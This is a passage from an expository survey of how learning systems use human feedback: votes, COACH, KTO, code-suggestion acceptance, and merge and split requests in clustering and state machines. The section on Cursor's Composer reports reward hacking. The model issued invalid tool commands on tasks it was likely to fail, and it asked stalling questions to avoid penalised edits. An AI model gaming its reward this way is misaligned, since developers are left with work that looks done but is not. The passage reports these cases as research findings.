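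All the workers therefore judged the same first step in that round, but whether they praised or criticized it depended on what the dog had done before. Workers whose dog had been bad gave the step an average of +9.8, those whose dog had been alright gave it −18.3, and those whose dog had been good gave it −10.8.

This is roughly what the third reading predicts. Its mathematical form is the advantage,

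$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total reward after taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the current policy, and *V*(*s*) is the expected total when the policy also chooses the action. Suppose that patients in group A survive 40 per cent of the time with no fluid, 60 per cent with the high dose and 80 per cent with the low dose. While the policy nearly always gives no fluid, the high dose has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and deserves an upvote. Once the policy has learned to give the low dose, the high dose has an advantage of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and deserves a downvote. The doctor hasn't changed their mind. Advise would treat these two votes as a contradiction and cancel them, and if the doctor had upvoted the high dose many times in the early days, it would need as many downvotes to forget them.

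The dog experiment does not fit the formula exactly. A dog that repeated its detour was doing no better or worse than usual, so under the formula its step should have scored about zero. The workers gave it a clearly negative score, at least as negative as the score for a dog that had abandoned the best route. People may expect a learner to improve and punish it when it doesn't. The experiment is good evidence that votes depend on the learner's past behaviour, but weaker evidence that they measure the advantage.

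COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this idea, uses the vote in place of the advantage in a standard learning rule. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, *f* for the vote and α for the step size, each vote changes the policy by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_{\theta}\,\pi(s, a)}{\pi(s, a)}$$

An upvote moves the policy along the gradient ∇π, which makes the action more likely, and a downvote moves it in the opposite direction. Dividing by the action's probability π compensates for common actions being voted on more often. If people's votes equal the advantage, the updates converge to a policy that no small change would improve.

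In the dosing example, suppose the policy keeps a score for each dose and converts the scores into probabilities with the usual exponential formula. The starting probabilities are again 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and α is 1, which is large but keeps the numbers simple. An upvote for the low dose raises its score by 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and lowers the others by 0.2 and 0.5, so its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.56. Once the low dose has reached 0.95, another upvote raises it only to 0.953, so the doctor can stop upvoting it with almost no effect on what the policy learns.

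But a downvote at that point has just as little effect, lowering the probability from 0.95 to 0.946. If the habit is wrong, the doctor will need many downvotes to correct it. For their robot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant that applies the vote directly to the action's score, which in this example would lower the probability to 0.87.

With this variant of COACH, one of the researchers taught the robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned only the three simpler ones and tended to forget earlier lessons. It failed to learn to travel back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, for example, because it lost part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder. The trainer knew both algorithms and deliberately used teaching strategies that COACH supports, so the test doesn't show how well a newcomer would do.

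### Votes from live users

*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) describes collecting votes on a much larger scale. In the game used, a person and a program collect matching cards in a shared 3D world. The person types instructions, such as where to go or which card to pick up, and can press a positive or negative button at any moment as the program carries them out. The program was first trained on 8,790 instructions from games between two people. The researchers then alternated between letting people play with it and retraining it on all the data collected so far.

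Over 11 rounds, the researchers gathered 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, at a cost of about $16,000. The share of instructions that the program carried out correctly rose from 66.7 to 82.1 per cent. Some of this rise could have come from players learning to give easier instructions, so the researchers had people play new games with both the first and the last version of the program, without telling them which one they had. The first version scored 70.4 per cent and the last 83.6, so most of the improvement came from the program rather than the players.

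Suhr and Artzi's learning rule is almost the same as COACH's, although they describe the votes as immediate rewards. Each vote counts as +1 or −1 and multiplies the gradient of the action's log-probability. They also weight old data by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the vote arrived, capped at 1. This weight shrinks as a downvoted action becomes less likely. Without it, repeated downvotes could produce ever larger changes to the policy.

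A second experiment compared several versions over five rounds. One version discarded all negative votes. It did about as well at first as the version that used both kinds, but in the fourth round it carried out 76.8 per cent of instructions correctly, against 81.0 per cent. Another version learned from new demonstrations instead of votes, with the same number of games per round. It did about as well as the version with votes over the three rounds it ran, but the demonstrations required a second person to play the program's part.

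These votes also complicate the case for the third reading, under which praise should fade as the learner improves. As the program improved, the share of its actions that received praise rose from 44.9 to 60.3 per cent. Players kept giving new instructions, so they may have been judging whether each one was going well, with little thought for the program's past performance. The right reading may depend on whether the expert is teaching one habit or supervising varied work.

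### Late votes and silence

People take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, according to MacGlashan and colleagues, and their robot made between 6 and 24 decisions in that time. COACH therefore applies each vote to the action from 6 steps earlier. It also spreads the vote further back using an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which older ones count for less. For ordinary votes, an action's weight fell by 5 per cent per step, so it halved in under half a second. For a special +4 reward, the weight fell by 0.01 per cent per step and took nearly four minutes to halve, so the trainer could praise a whole exercise at once.

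Suhr and Artzi also corrected for a delay of 0.2 seconds, but 37 per cent of actions still had no vote. They filled some of the gaps by copying each vote to earlier actions that had none, going back at most eight actions. This raised the share of actions with a vote from 63.1 to 82.2 per cent without increasing the error rate, but the program learned only slightly faster.

A doctor who clicks on a particular dose in a patient's record avoids the problem of reaction time. But the doctor may downvote the last dose before the patient got worse when the mistake came hours earlier, and no fixed delay will correct for that.

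Silence is harder to interpret, because it can mean that the expert approves, disapproves or wasn't looking. Suppose a doctor comments on 90 per cent of wrong doses but only 30 per cent of right ones. Silence is then seven times as likely after a right dose (0.7) as after a wrong one (0.1), which makes it stronger evidence than an upvote from an expert with *C* = 0.8, where the ratio is 4. But if the doctor stopped reading halfway down the list, silence on the remaining doses is not evidence either way. Cederborg and colleagues gave teachers different instructions about silence and tried different interpretations of it, and found that both affected how useful the data was. A hospital could therefore tell its doctors how their silence will be interpreted, and add a "not reviewed" button for doses they haven't checked.

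### Good and bad labels for language models

A language model is also a policy, with the prompt as the situation and the reply as the action. Developers have usually trained such models on comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two replies. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a popular method for training on comparisons. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) showed in *KTO* that labelling single replies "good" or "bad" can work as well as comparisons. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

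The method starts with a copy of the model from before training and measures how much more likely the new model is to give a reply *y* to a prompt *x*:

$$r = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

It compares *r* with a reference point *z*₀, which measures how far the model's replies in general have moved from the old ones. The value of a labelled reply is then

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_{D}\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_{U}\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

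Here σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, β sets how quickly it flattens, and the two λs set how much good and bad labels count. Training raises *v*, which makes good replies more likely and bad ones less likely, relative to the reference point. The label is a fixed judgement, as in policy shaping, but its effect depends on what the model already does, as in COACH. With β at 0.1, a label has less than 3 per cent of its full effect once *r* is 50 away from *z*₀. A long reply can reach that distance because *r* adds up over every word. A "good" label therefore changes little when the model has already learned the lesson. For the same reason, it has little effect on a reply that training has made much less likely, which is useful if the label is a mistake and harmful if it comes from the one expert who was right.

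KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test, KTO raised a model's score on school mathematics problems to 53.5 per cent, compared with 40.0 per cent for DPO, and still reached 50.0 per cent when it used only one reply from each pair. It also outperformed DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model after the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the good replies and gave the rest more weight. But most of the labels in these tests came from splitting comparisons into a "good" and a "bad" half, so the tests are weaker evidence about votes that people cast on single replies.

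*Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2024) proved that training a model to tell good replies from bad ones also lowers an upper limit on DPO's error, which helps explain why pairs are unnecessary. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that can learn stably from negative labels alone, which would suit an expert who speaks up only when something is wrong. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) used both positive and negative labels to adapt models to individual users.

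### Accepted and rejected code suggestions

Programming tools collect votes without asking for them. The tool suggests some code, and the programmer presses a key to accept it or carries on typing. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how the company Cursor trains its suggestion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

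$$0.75p - 0.25(1 - p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. A hospital that wanted dose recommendations only when doctors would accept at least 90 per cent of them could score each accepted recommendation 0.1 and each rejected one −0.9.

Cursor's new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1 per cent, so the benefit came almost entirely from removing unwanted suggestions. The training rule requires votes on the current model's suggestions, so Cursor releases a new version and collects fresh data every 1.5 to 2 hours.

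Accepting a code suggestion is a less deliberate judgement than a doctor's upvote. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) reports that programmers accept only about 30 per cent of the suggestions that JetBrains' tools show, so most of the data consists of suggestions they passed over. An open-source system described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* records a rejection if the programmer does not accept within 10 seconds, even if they were still thinking. Acceptance also varies with the person. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) found that accepted suggestions tended to go to programmers who had accepted more in the past.

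Acceptance can also reward the wrong thing. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised its Copilot tool for the highest acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour short, simple suggestions, so it also began to count how many accepted characters stayed in the code. An early version of its reinforcement learning then favoured long suggestions padded with comments, so the developers penalised unnecessary comments. For a related tool that predicts a programmer's next edit, GitHub used another AI model to grade suggestions during training and programmers' acceptances to decide which version to release.

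*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes similar training for Composer, a Cursor model for longer programming tasks. Composer learns from users' reactions, and Cursor can release a new version every five hours. In one comparison, the new version's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code than the previous version's, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

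Composer also learned to exploit the absence of a penalty. The developers had discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool, so those examples carried no penalty, and the model began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The developers fixed this by counting those examples as bad. Later, the model started asking users clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward again.

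## How does a learner use a merge or a split?

Votes cannot change how a policy groups situations. Suppose group E in the dosing example includes both patients with healthy hearts and patients with heart failure. A downvote on the high dose makes the policy less likely to give it to any of them. To treat the two kinds of patient differently, the learner has to split the group, often without knowing where the doctor would divide it. Most of the theory about merge and split requests comes from clustering, in which a program sorts data into groups without labelled examples.

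### Merge and split requests in clustering

*Clustering with Interactive Feedback* (Balcan and Blum, 2008) describes a model in which the user has a target grouping in mind. In each round, the algorithm proposes a grouping of all the records, and the user replies with one request, either to split a group that contains records from more than one target group or to merge two groups that belong to the same target group. If neither request applies, the proposal is correct. The user doesn't say how to split a group, and the algorithm can't choose which mistake the user points out.

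Their simplest example uses points on a line. Suppose a hospital orders 64 patients from lowest to highest blood pressure, and the doctor thinks the first 20 need different treatment from the rest. The algorithm starts with a single group. It cuts a group in half when the doctor asks for a split and joins two groups when the doctor asks for a merge. Four splits find the cutoff and leave five groups: patients 1–16, 17–20, 21–24, 25–32 and 33–64. Three merges then join the first two groups into one and the last three into another.

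Each split halves the only group that contains the cutoff, so with *m* records the doctor needs at most about log₂ *m* splits, and no more merges than splits. That is at most 12 requests for 64 patients and 40 for a million. If the line has *k* target groups instead of two, the number of requests grows in proportion to *k* log *m*.

Groups that depend on several features can be much harder to find. A doctor might define each group by a list of conditions, such as "low blood pressure and a healthy heart". For *k* groups defined this way from *n* yes-or-no features, the number of requests that Balcan and Blum's efficient algorithm needs may grow like *n*^(*k*−1). With 20 features, this is around 20 for two groups but over three million for six. They also found a general method whose number of requests grows only with the cube of *k*, but it takes too much computation to be practical and may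 show the user many more groups than the target contains.

### Editing groups that are already in use

Balcan and Blum's algorithms can start from any grouping and rearrange everything after each request. In *Local algorithms for interactive clustering*, Awasthi, Balcan and Voevodski (2013) argue that this is unrealistic for a system that people already use. A news site, for example, cannot show its readers a series of bad groupings to find a good one. The journal version (2017) adds that users tend to see changes they didn't ask for as pointless or harmful.

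Their algorithms are therefore local, meaning a request can move only the records in the groups it names. If the doctor in the dosing example has approved groups A and B and then complains about C, nobody has to check A and B again.

The program first builds a similarity tree by starting with every record on its own and repeatedly joining the two branches whose records are most similar on average. To split a group, it follows the group's records down from the top of the tree until they first divide between two branches, and cuts the group there. To merge two groups, it finds the lowest branch that holds a large enough share of each and makes a new group from their records on that branch. Their remaining records stay in their original groups, so a merge can turn two groups into three.

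This works if the target grouping is "stable", meaning any part of a target group is more similar, on average, to the rest of that group than to any part of another group. The tree then collects each target group in full before joining it to anything else.

Two numbers measure how far the current grouping is from the target:

- The overclustering error δₒ counts how many target groups each current group touches beyond the first, and adds these up.
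- The underclustering error δᵤ counts how many current groups each target group is spread across beyond the first, and adds these up.

Suppose the doctor wants to join C and D, divide E by heart failure and keep the other groups. The target then has *k* = 6 groups. E touches two of them, so δₒ is 1, and the combined group C and D is spread across two current groups, so δᵤ is also 1. If *n* is the number of records, Awasthi and colleagues proved that the program reaches the target after at most

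$$\delta_o \text{ splits} \quad \text{and} \quad 2(\delta_u + k)\,\log_{1/(1-\eta)} n \text{ merges}$$

The noise parameter η (eta) is the share of each group that must belong to the same target group before the user may ask for a merge. When η is 0.75, up to a quarter of each group may belong elsewhere. The proof requires η to be above 0.5, because otherwise two unrelated branches of the tree could both hold enough records from the two groups, and the program might pick the wrong one.

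The logarithm appears because a merge may move only some of the records that belong together. At the start, the current groups divide the target groups into δᵤ + *k* fragments, seven in the example. Until all the groups are pure, each merge moves at least a share η of some fragment into a group that contains nothing else. With η at 0.75, a fragment of 60 records would shrink to at most 15, then 3, then none. The factor of 2 allows for the merges that join the pure groups afterwards.

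For the dosing example, the limits on the number of merges are:

| η | 60 records | 60,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 80 | 215 |
| 0.75 | 41 | 111 |
| 0.90 | 24 | 66 |

The guarantee is of little use for 60 records, because if the program started with every patient in a separate group, the doctor could build the target with 54 merges and no theory. With 60,000 records, that would take 59,994 merges, so the guarantee is far more useful. Both figures are worst cases. In the example, one split and one merge would be enough if the program carried them out perfectly.

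"Noise" also has a narrow meaning here, since the user may ask to merge groups that are partly mixed but must never ask to split a pure group. *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*, discussed below, also considers feedback that is wrong. Awasthi and colleagues relax the merge rule further in a second model, where the user may ask to merge two groups if each contains at least one record from the same target group. The proof for this model assumes that the user picks at random among all the permitted merges, which a doctor is unlikely to do.

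### Tests on business listings and forum posts

Awasthi and colleagues tested their splitting method on Google's business listings, where each group should contain the records of one business. Users report errors, such as a listing with one firm's name and another's address, and human operators then request splits or merges. The researchers tested whether each method could split 20 groups known to mix businesses in two without separating any business's records. The similarity tree succeeded in 19 cases, a standard method that divides records around two central examples in 13, and one that prefers pieces of similar size in only 3. When the researchers instead counted wrongly grouped pairs of records, the tree and the two-centre method did about equally well, with 12 ties and 4 wins each.

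The researchers tested the whole procedure on five samples of about 300 posts from 20 online forums. They first moved about half of the posts to wrong groups, and a program with access to the correct grouping then made permitted requests at random. When η was high, the learner found the target after a limited number of requests. When merges could be less pure, it often came close to the target but couldn't reach it, because some unusual posts were in the wrong place in the tree. The results were much better when only about 5 per cent of posts started in the wrong group and the researchers had removed the four most unusual posts from each forum, and the learner then often needed fewer than 100 requests.

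One difficult sample of 301 posts took 7,573 requests, or about 25 per post, so a person could have labelled every post by hand with much less effort. The experiment showed that the method depends on how well the similarity measure matches the expert's idea of a group. A human might do better than the simulated user by starting with the worst mistakes, but the experiment didn't test this.

### What a merge does to a policy

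A merge gives the learner more records for choosing a group's action, which reduces the effect of chance. But if the groups differ, the records from one will bias the estimate for the other.

Suppose the learner wants to estimate the average outcome in group C, with its 5 records, and could merge it with D, which has 7. Let σ be the standard deviation of individual outcomes, which for simplicity is the same in both groups, and let Δ be the difference between the groups' true averages. The expected squared error of the estimate is

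$$\text{separate: } \frac{\sigma^2}{5} \qquad\qquad \text{merged: } \frac{\sigma^2}{12} + \left(\frac{7}{12}\,\Delta\right)^2$$

The last term is the bias. Seven of the twelve records come from D, so they pull the estimate seven-twelfths of the way towards D's average. Setting the two errors equal shows that the merge improves the estimate only if

$$\Delta < \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{7}} \approx 0.59\,\sigma$$

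If about 70 per cent of patients survive, σ is about 0.46, so the merge helps if the two survival rates differ by less than about 27 percentage points. With a hundred times as many records in each group, the limit would be 2.7 points. Merges are therefore most useful when data are sparse, and they can become harmful as records accumulate.

The formula gives the same limit for group D. This limit is also the standard error of the observed difference between the groups, which is roughly how much that difference would vary by chance. So a merge helps when the true difference is too small to detect reliably from the records. The learner can't determine from its own data whether the difference is that small, but a doctor may know that there is no medical reason for C and D to differ.

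In practice, the learner has to compare doses, and each dose has even fewer records than the group as a whole. If one patient in C and two in D received the high dose, the limit for that dose is 1.22σ. A merge can therefore improve the estimates for rare doses even when the groups differ considerably. But it pools the records for every dose, and C and D may respond similarly to one dose and differently to another, so the doctor should ask whether the same dose would suit both groups rather than whether their patients do equally well.

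The learner can also pool the records partially, much as it can count a prior rule as a few imaginary patients. Suppose each record from D counts as half a record when the learner estimates the average for C. If the groups are identical, the typical error falls from 0.45σ to 0.31σ, close to the 0.29σ of a full merge. Partial pooling also helps as long as the groups' averages differ by less than 0.79σ, compared with 0.59σ for a full merge. For groups this small, partial pooling is almost as accurate as a full merge if the doctor is right, and it adds less error if the doctor is wrong.

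### What a split does, and where to make it

A split can correct an error that more data would never fix. Suppose two-thirds of the patients in group E have healthy hearts and the rest have heart failure. With the high dose, 80 per cent of patients with healthy hearts survive, but only 30 per cent of those with heart failure do. With the low dose, 60 per cent of each survive. Across the whole group, survival is 63 per cent with the high dose and 60 per cent with the low dose, so the learner will recommend the high dose to everyone, however many records it has. After a split, it can recommend the low dose to patients with heart failure, which raises survival in the whole group to 73 per cent.

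However, a split leaves the learner with fewer records for each part. Suppose E has 12 records, 8 from patients with healthy hearts and 4 from patients with heart failure. By the same calculation as before, separate estimates are more accurate only if the true averages differ by more than 0.61σ. If they differ by 0.3σ, E would need more than 50 records in the same proportions for separate estimates to be more accurate. A doctor can therefore be right that two kinds of patient differ and still make the estimates worse by separating them too early. The learner could save the request until it has enough records, or split the group but still share some data between the parts.

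The doctor also hasn't said where to make the split. The learner could use the similarity tree, but if most of the recorded measurements reflect age, the tree may separate old patients from young ones and leave patients with heart failure in both halves.

The learner could instead search for the feature that most affects which dose works best. This focuses on the decision, but it is unreliable with 12 records. If the data include 20 irrelevant features, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of showing a misleading difference, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will.

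*A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning* (2017) models a split without a stated border by breaking the group into single records, which the user can then merge again. This avoids guessing the border, but a dosing policy would have almost no basis for a recommendation until the records are merged. With so few records, it is probably best to ask the doctor a follow-up question, since the answer "heart failure" would be enough to place the border.

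Programs can also decide on merges and splits without an expert. *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2025) uses them to turn a neural network's policy into a set of simple formulas, each covering one region of situations. A situation belongs to the region with the nearest centre. As the program follows the network through a task, it measures how far each formula's actions differ from the network's. If the average difference within a region becomes too large, the program starts a new region at the current situation, provided this is far enough from the existing region's centre. It merges neighbouring regions when their formulas are nearly the same.

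In a task of driving a toy car out of a valley, the formulas averaged 93.5, the same as the network. In a navigation task they averaged 12.7, compared with 16.6 for the network, partly because they sometimes failed to avoid a pit. The program treats all differences from the network alike, even though precision matters more near the pit. An expert could convey this by asking for a split there, though the researchers did not try it.

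### Tools that let experts edit groups

Experts need a convenient way to request merges and splits. Saket, Das and colleagues (2019) designed a tool called *Geono-Cluster* with biologists who study how genetic risks of disease vary between populations. They had been writing code to regroup their data. In Geono-Cluster, the biologists merge two clusters by dragging one onto the other, and split a cluster by drawing a loop around some of its points and dragging them out. An early version made them click on each point, which they found tedious.

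The loop shows roughly where to cut, which is more information than the expert gives in Balcan and Blum's model. The program then tries several clustering methods and settings, compares each result with the grouping the biologist has just made, and recommends the closest matches. A recommendation can rearrange clusters that the biologist didn't touch, so these edits are not local. If no method reproduces the requested grouping, the program still shows the nearest result, which may look quite different.

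Six biologists tried the tool on their own data, and Saket and colleagues call the results initial evidence that it helps experts create and refine clusters. The interviews also showed that a merge can depend on the research question. One biologist merged Americans, East Asians and Europeans into one cluster because the project compared Africans with everyone else. Similarly, groups C and D might belong together for fluid doses but apart for vasopressors, so a hospital should ask the doctor before reusing a merge for a different decision.

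Other tools give the user's edits an adjustable weight. *Interactive Steering of Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) presents ReVision, in which users merge, remove and rebuild branches in a tree of documents. Users guide the program with a second tree, which contains constraints, and a higher weight usually makes the result resemble that tree more closely. But all such tools are designed for users who already know what the groups should be. *Clustering with a Reject Option* (2016) argues that merges and splits can be too hard for someone just starting to explore a data set, and proposes letting the user reject clusters instead.

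### Vetoing a merge in a state machine

A bad merge in clustering affects only the records in the groups involved, but in a system that makes sequences of decisions, it can also affect everything that follows. *Human in the Loop* (Hammerschmidt, State and Verwer, 2017) studies merges in finite state machines, which consist of states and rules for moving between them. One type, the Mealy machine, also produces an output at each step. It is similar to a policy with memory because its output depends on both the latest input and its current state.

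The learner starts with a tree of all the recorded sequences, in which sequences that begin the same way share a path. It then merges states that seem to have similar futures. After each merge, it must also combine any later states that the same inputs lead to, because each input must lead from a given state to only one next state. Merges can create loops, which let the machine handle sequences that weren't in the recordings. The standard algorithm scores every possible merge by the evidence for it and carries out the highest-scoring one, repeating this until no good merges remain.

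The interactive version shows the expert a diagram of the current machine and a ranked list of possible merges. The expert can pick one, undo the last step, force or forbid particular merges, or let the program carry out the next several merges. This reverses the roles in Balcan and Blum's model, since the program proposes the merges and the expert decides whether to accept them.

Hammerschmidt and colleagues illustrated the tool by trying to recover a known Mealy machine from 1,000 sequences it had produced. The automatic version produced the wrong machine. Two of its merges had a score of zero, which meant that the data contained no evidence for or against them. In the interactive version, the expert saw that the program was about to make the first of these merges, set a minimum score of 10, restarted, skipped ahead 35 steps and continued. The program then recovered the correct machine.

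Groups C and D have the same problem. The learner may find no difference between them only because it has too few records to detect one reliably. The pooling calculation shows that merging may still be worthwhile, but only if the true difference is small, and a score of zero does not show that it is.

The example is a demonstration with a known answer, and the researchers did not measure how much the interaction helps in general. The automatic version can also recover the right machine if someone sets a suitable minimum score beforehand, but an expert can see when the program reaches a doubtful merge and doesn't have to run it repeatedly to find a good setting. Hammerschmidt and colleagues found it most useful to let the program handle well-supported merges and involve the expert only when the best score fell below a threshold.

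### Rules and skills that language-model agents maintain

An agent built on a language model can store part of its policy as written rules. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to maintain these rules. The agent first attempts a set of training tasks, with several tries at the ones it fails. GPT-4 then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task and looks for patterns among successes on different tasks. It can add, edit, upvote or downvote a rule. A new rule starts with a count of 2. Upvotes and edits add 1, downvotes subtract 1, and the program deletes the rule when its count reaches 0. The program puts the remaining rules in the agent's prompt for each new task.

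A model, not a human, casts these votes. They also differ slightly in meaning from a doctor's votes, because the model is instructed to downvote a rule that contradicts or duplicates another, so a downvote can mean "wrong" or "redundant". Deleting a duplicate leaves one rule, as a merge would, but that rule keeps only its own count, whereas a true merge could add the two counts together. ExpeL has no operation for splitting a rule, although the model can edit a rule that is too broad or add narrower ones.

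ExpeL answered 39 per cent of questions correctly on HotpotQA, a test that involves looking up facts in Wikipedia, compared with 28 per cent for a similar agent without the learned rules and examples. The researchers also tried rules they had written themselves after studying the agent's mistakes, but the score with these was only 32 per cent. This is some evidence that a program can write better rules than people who have seen the same errors. However, the comparison covers only one list of human rules on one test, and the score with rules extracted by the weaker GPT-3.5 was also 32 per cent.

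*SkillOps* (Song, Pu and Zhao, 2026) applies similar maintenance to skills, which are stored procedures that an agent can reuse. Each skill has a description of when it applies, what it does, what it produces, how to check the result and how it can fail. The maintenance program merges duplicate skills, keeping the more useful one, and retires rarely useful skills that have a duplicate. It can also repair skills and add missing checks or converters between them. It follows fixed rules, with no human approval and almost no use of a language model.

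On simulated household tasks with a library of 200 skills, the full system succeeded 79.5 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 71.9 per cent without merging and 73.2 per cent without retirement. But removing the entire maintenance stage also gave 71.9 per cent, so these figures do not show how much each operation contributes on its own. When Song and colleagues gave the maintained library to seven other agents, the improvement ranged from zero to 2.9 percentage points.

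The table shows who makes the decisions in each system. A program carries out the resulting changes in all of them.

| System | Who proposes a change | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues' method | A person, or a simulated user in the forum tests | The same person or simulated user |
| Geono-Cluster | A person, by dragging clusters or points | The person, who can choose among the program's recommendations |
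| Interactive state merging | A program, which ranks possible merges | A person |
| Deproost and colleagues' method | A program, using fixed thresholds | The program |
| ExpeL | A language model | The language model, with a program counting votes |
| SkillOps | A program, using fixed rules | The program |

None of these systems gives a human expert all four signals. ExpeL would be easy to adapt because its rules are in plain language, and Zhao and colleagues point out that users can inspect, change or remove them. An expert could add more to SkillOps, which detects duplicates mainly by checking whether two skills have identical text. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss skills that do the same thing in different words. A doctor who merges groups C and D makes this harder kind of judgement, because the patients' records differ and only medical knowledge shows that the difference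 doesn't matter.

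## How much does each kind of feedback tell the learner, and what does it cost the expert?

A doctor can cast a vote in seconds, but has to study several groups before asking for a merge and may need much longer to write a good rule. To use its doctors' time well, a hospital needs to know how much the learner gains from each of these and how long each takes.

### Measuring feedback in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If the learner gives the possible answers to a question the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its uncertainty is

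$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i}$$

A fair coin toss has an uncertainty, *H*, of 1 bit, and a choice among three equally likely doses has an uncertainty of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The information in a piece of feedback is the drop in *H* that it causes, averaged over all the answers the expert might give.

In the policy-shaping example, the learner's starting probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 have an uncertainty of 1.49 bits. The two upvotes for the low dose cut this to 0.66 bits, a drop of 0.83 bits. The average drop from two votes is smaller, because an upvote and a downvote would cancel out and leave the uncertainty at 1.49 bits.

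On average, a message can't carry more bits than the logarithm, to base 2, of the number of different messages the expert could have sent. A vote has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit. If the expert errs one time in five, the limit falls to

$$1 - \left(0.2 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.2} + 0.8 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.8}\right) \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}$$

A modest error rate therefore removes nearly three-quarters of the information in a vote. The table gives the limits for other kinds of feedback in the dosing example, which has six groups. The limits in every row except the second are for a doctor who makes no mistakes.

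| Feedback | Possible messages | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 2 | 1 bit |
| Vote, wrong one time in five | 2 | 0.28 bits |
| Answer to "Should C and D be one group?" | 2 | 1 bit |
| Choice of the right dose | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Naming one group to split | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| Naming one pair of groups to merge | 15 | 3.9 bits |
| Naming one group to split and one of 20 features to split it by | 120 | 6.9 bits |
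| Rule with two conditions | 4,560 | 12.2 bits |

The last row covers rules such as "If the patient has fluid on the lungs and normal blood pressure, never give the high dose." With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 190 pairs of features and four combinations of values for each pair. The rule can recommend or forbid any of three doses, which gives six possible instructions and 190 × 4 × 6 = 4,560 possible rules. Adding conditions increases that number, and free text allows far more. A rule also applies to many cases at once. If a rule covers 100 situations and the learner treats each one separately, the doctor would have to vote in all 100 to teach the same lesson.

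The figures for merges and splits depend on whether the doctor or the program picks the groups. A doctor who looks through all six groups and picks C and D to merge has chosen one of 15 pairs. If the program picks C and D, the doctor only has to say yes or no to the merge. That answer gives no more information than a vote, but the doctor studies two groups instead of six.

### Answers the learner could have predicted

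These limits apply only if the learner has no idea what the expert will answer. If the learner is already 94 per cent sure that the low dose is right for group A, another vote on that dose from a doctor who errs one time in five carries only about 0.07 bits on average, compared with 0.28 when the learner was undecided. Likewise, if the records already show that patients with fluid on the lungs do badly on the high dose, a rule that forbids it adds little to what the learner knows, however many patients the rule covers.

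In the virtual-reality experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, 93 per cent of prompted votes and 78 per cent of volunteered ones were positive. A learner that expected these rates could get at most 0.37 bits of information from each prompted vote and 0.76 bits from each volunteered one. Prompted participants gave three-quarters more votes on average, but their votes could provide only about 3.4 bits per participant, compared with 4.0 bits for participants who volunteered their votes. This calculation leaves out the timing of volunteered votes, which may also be informative.

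### A bit more, a bit less

With relative feedback, the expert says in which direction an action should change. Suppose the dosing policy could choose among 16 amounts of fluid and the doctor objects to the eighth smallest. A downvote leaves 15 possibilities, but "less" leaves only 7.

*CueLearner* tests this idea with a neural network that learns to predict the teacher's corrections. The network repeatedly adjusts each action the policy proposes until the changes become very small. It guides the policy in every second training episode, without needing the teacher there, and the learner explores by itself in the other episodes.

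In the first test, a program played billiards and earned a reward only when it pocketed a ball. With 500 to 1,000 relative labels, it needed about a third less training. Getting the same improvement from votes took five times as many labels. In the second test, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything. It learned to do this with 350 to 500 relative labels, or with almost ten times as many votes. Simulated teachers provided the labels in both tests.

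Votes are easier to predict than relative feedback, which explains more of the fivefold difference than the number of possible answers does. Relative feedback has three possible answers and a vote has two, too small a gap to account for the difference. In billiards, a shot got a positive vote only if it was within 5 degrees of the correct direction. A random shot is that close about 3 per cent of the time, so the vote is nearly always "wrong" and carries about 0.18 bits. Whether the shot should turn clockwise or anticlockwise is close to a coin toss, so that answer carries about 1 bit, or between five and six times as much. For the robot, whose votes had a tolerance of 20 degrees, the same calculation gives a ratio of only two or three, which leaves most of the tenfold difference unexplained.

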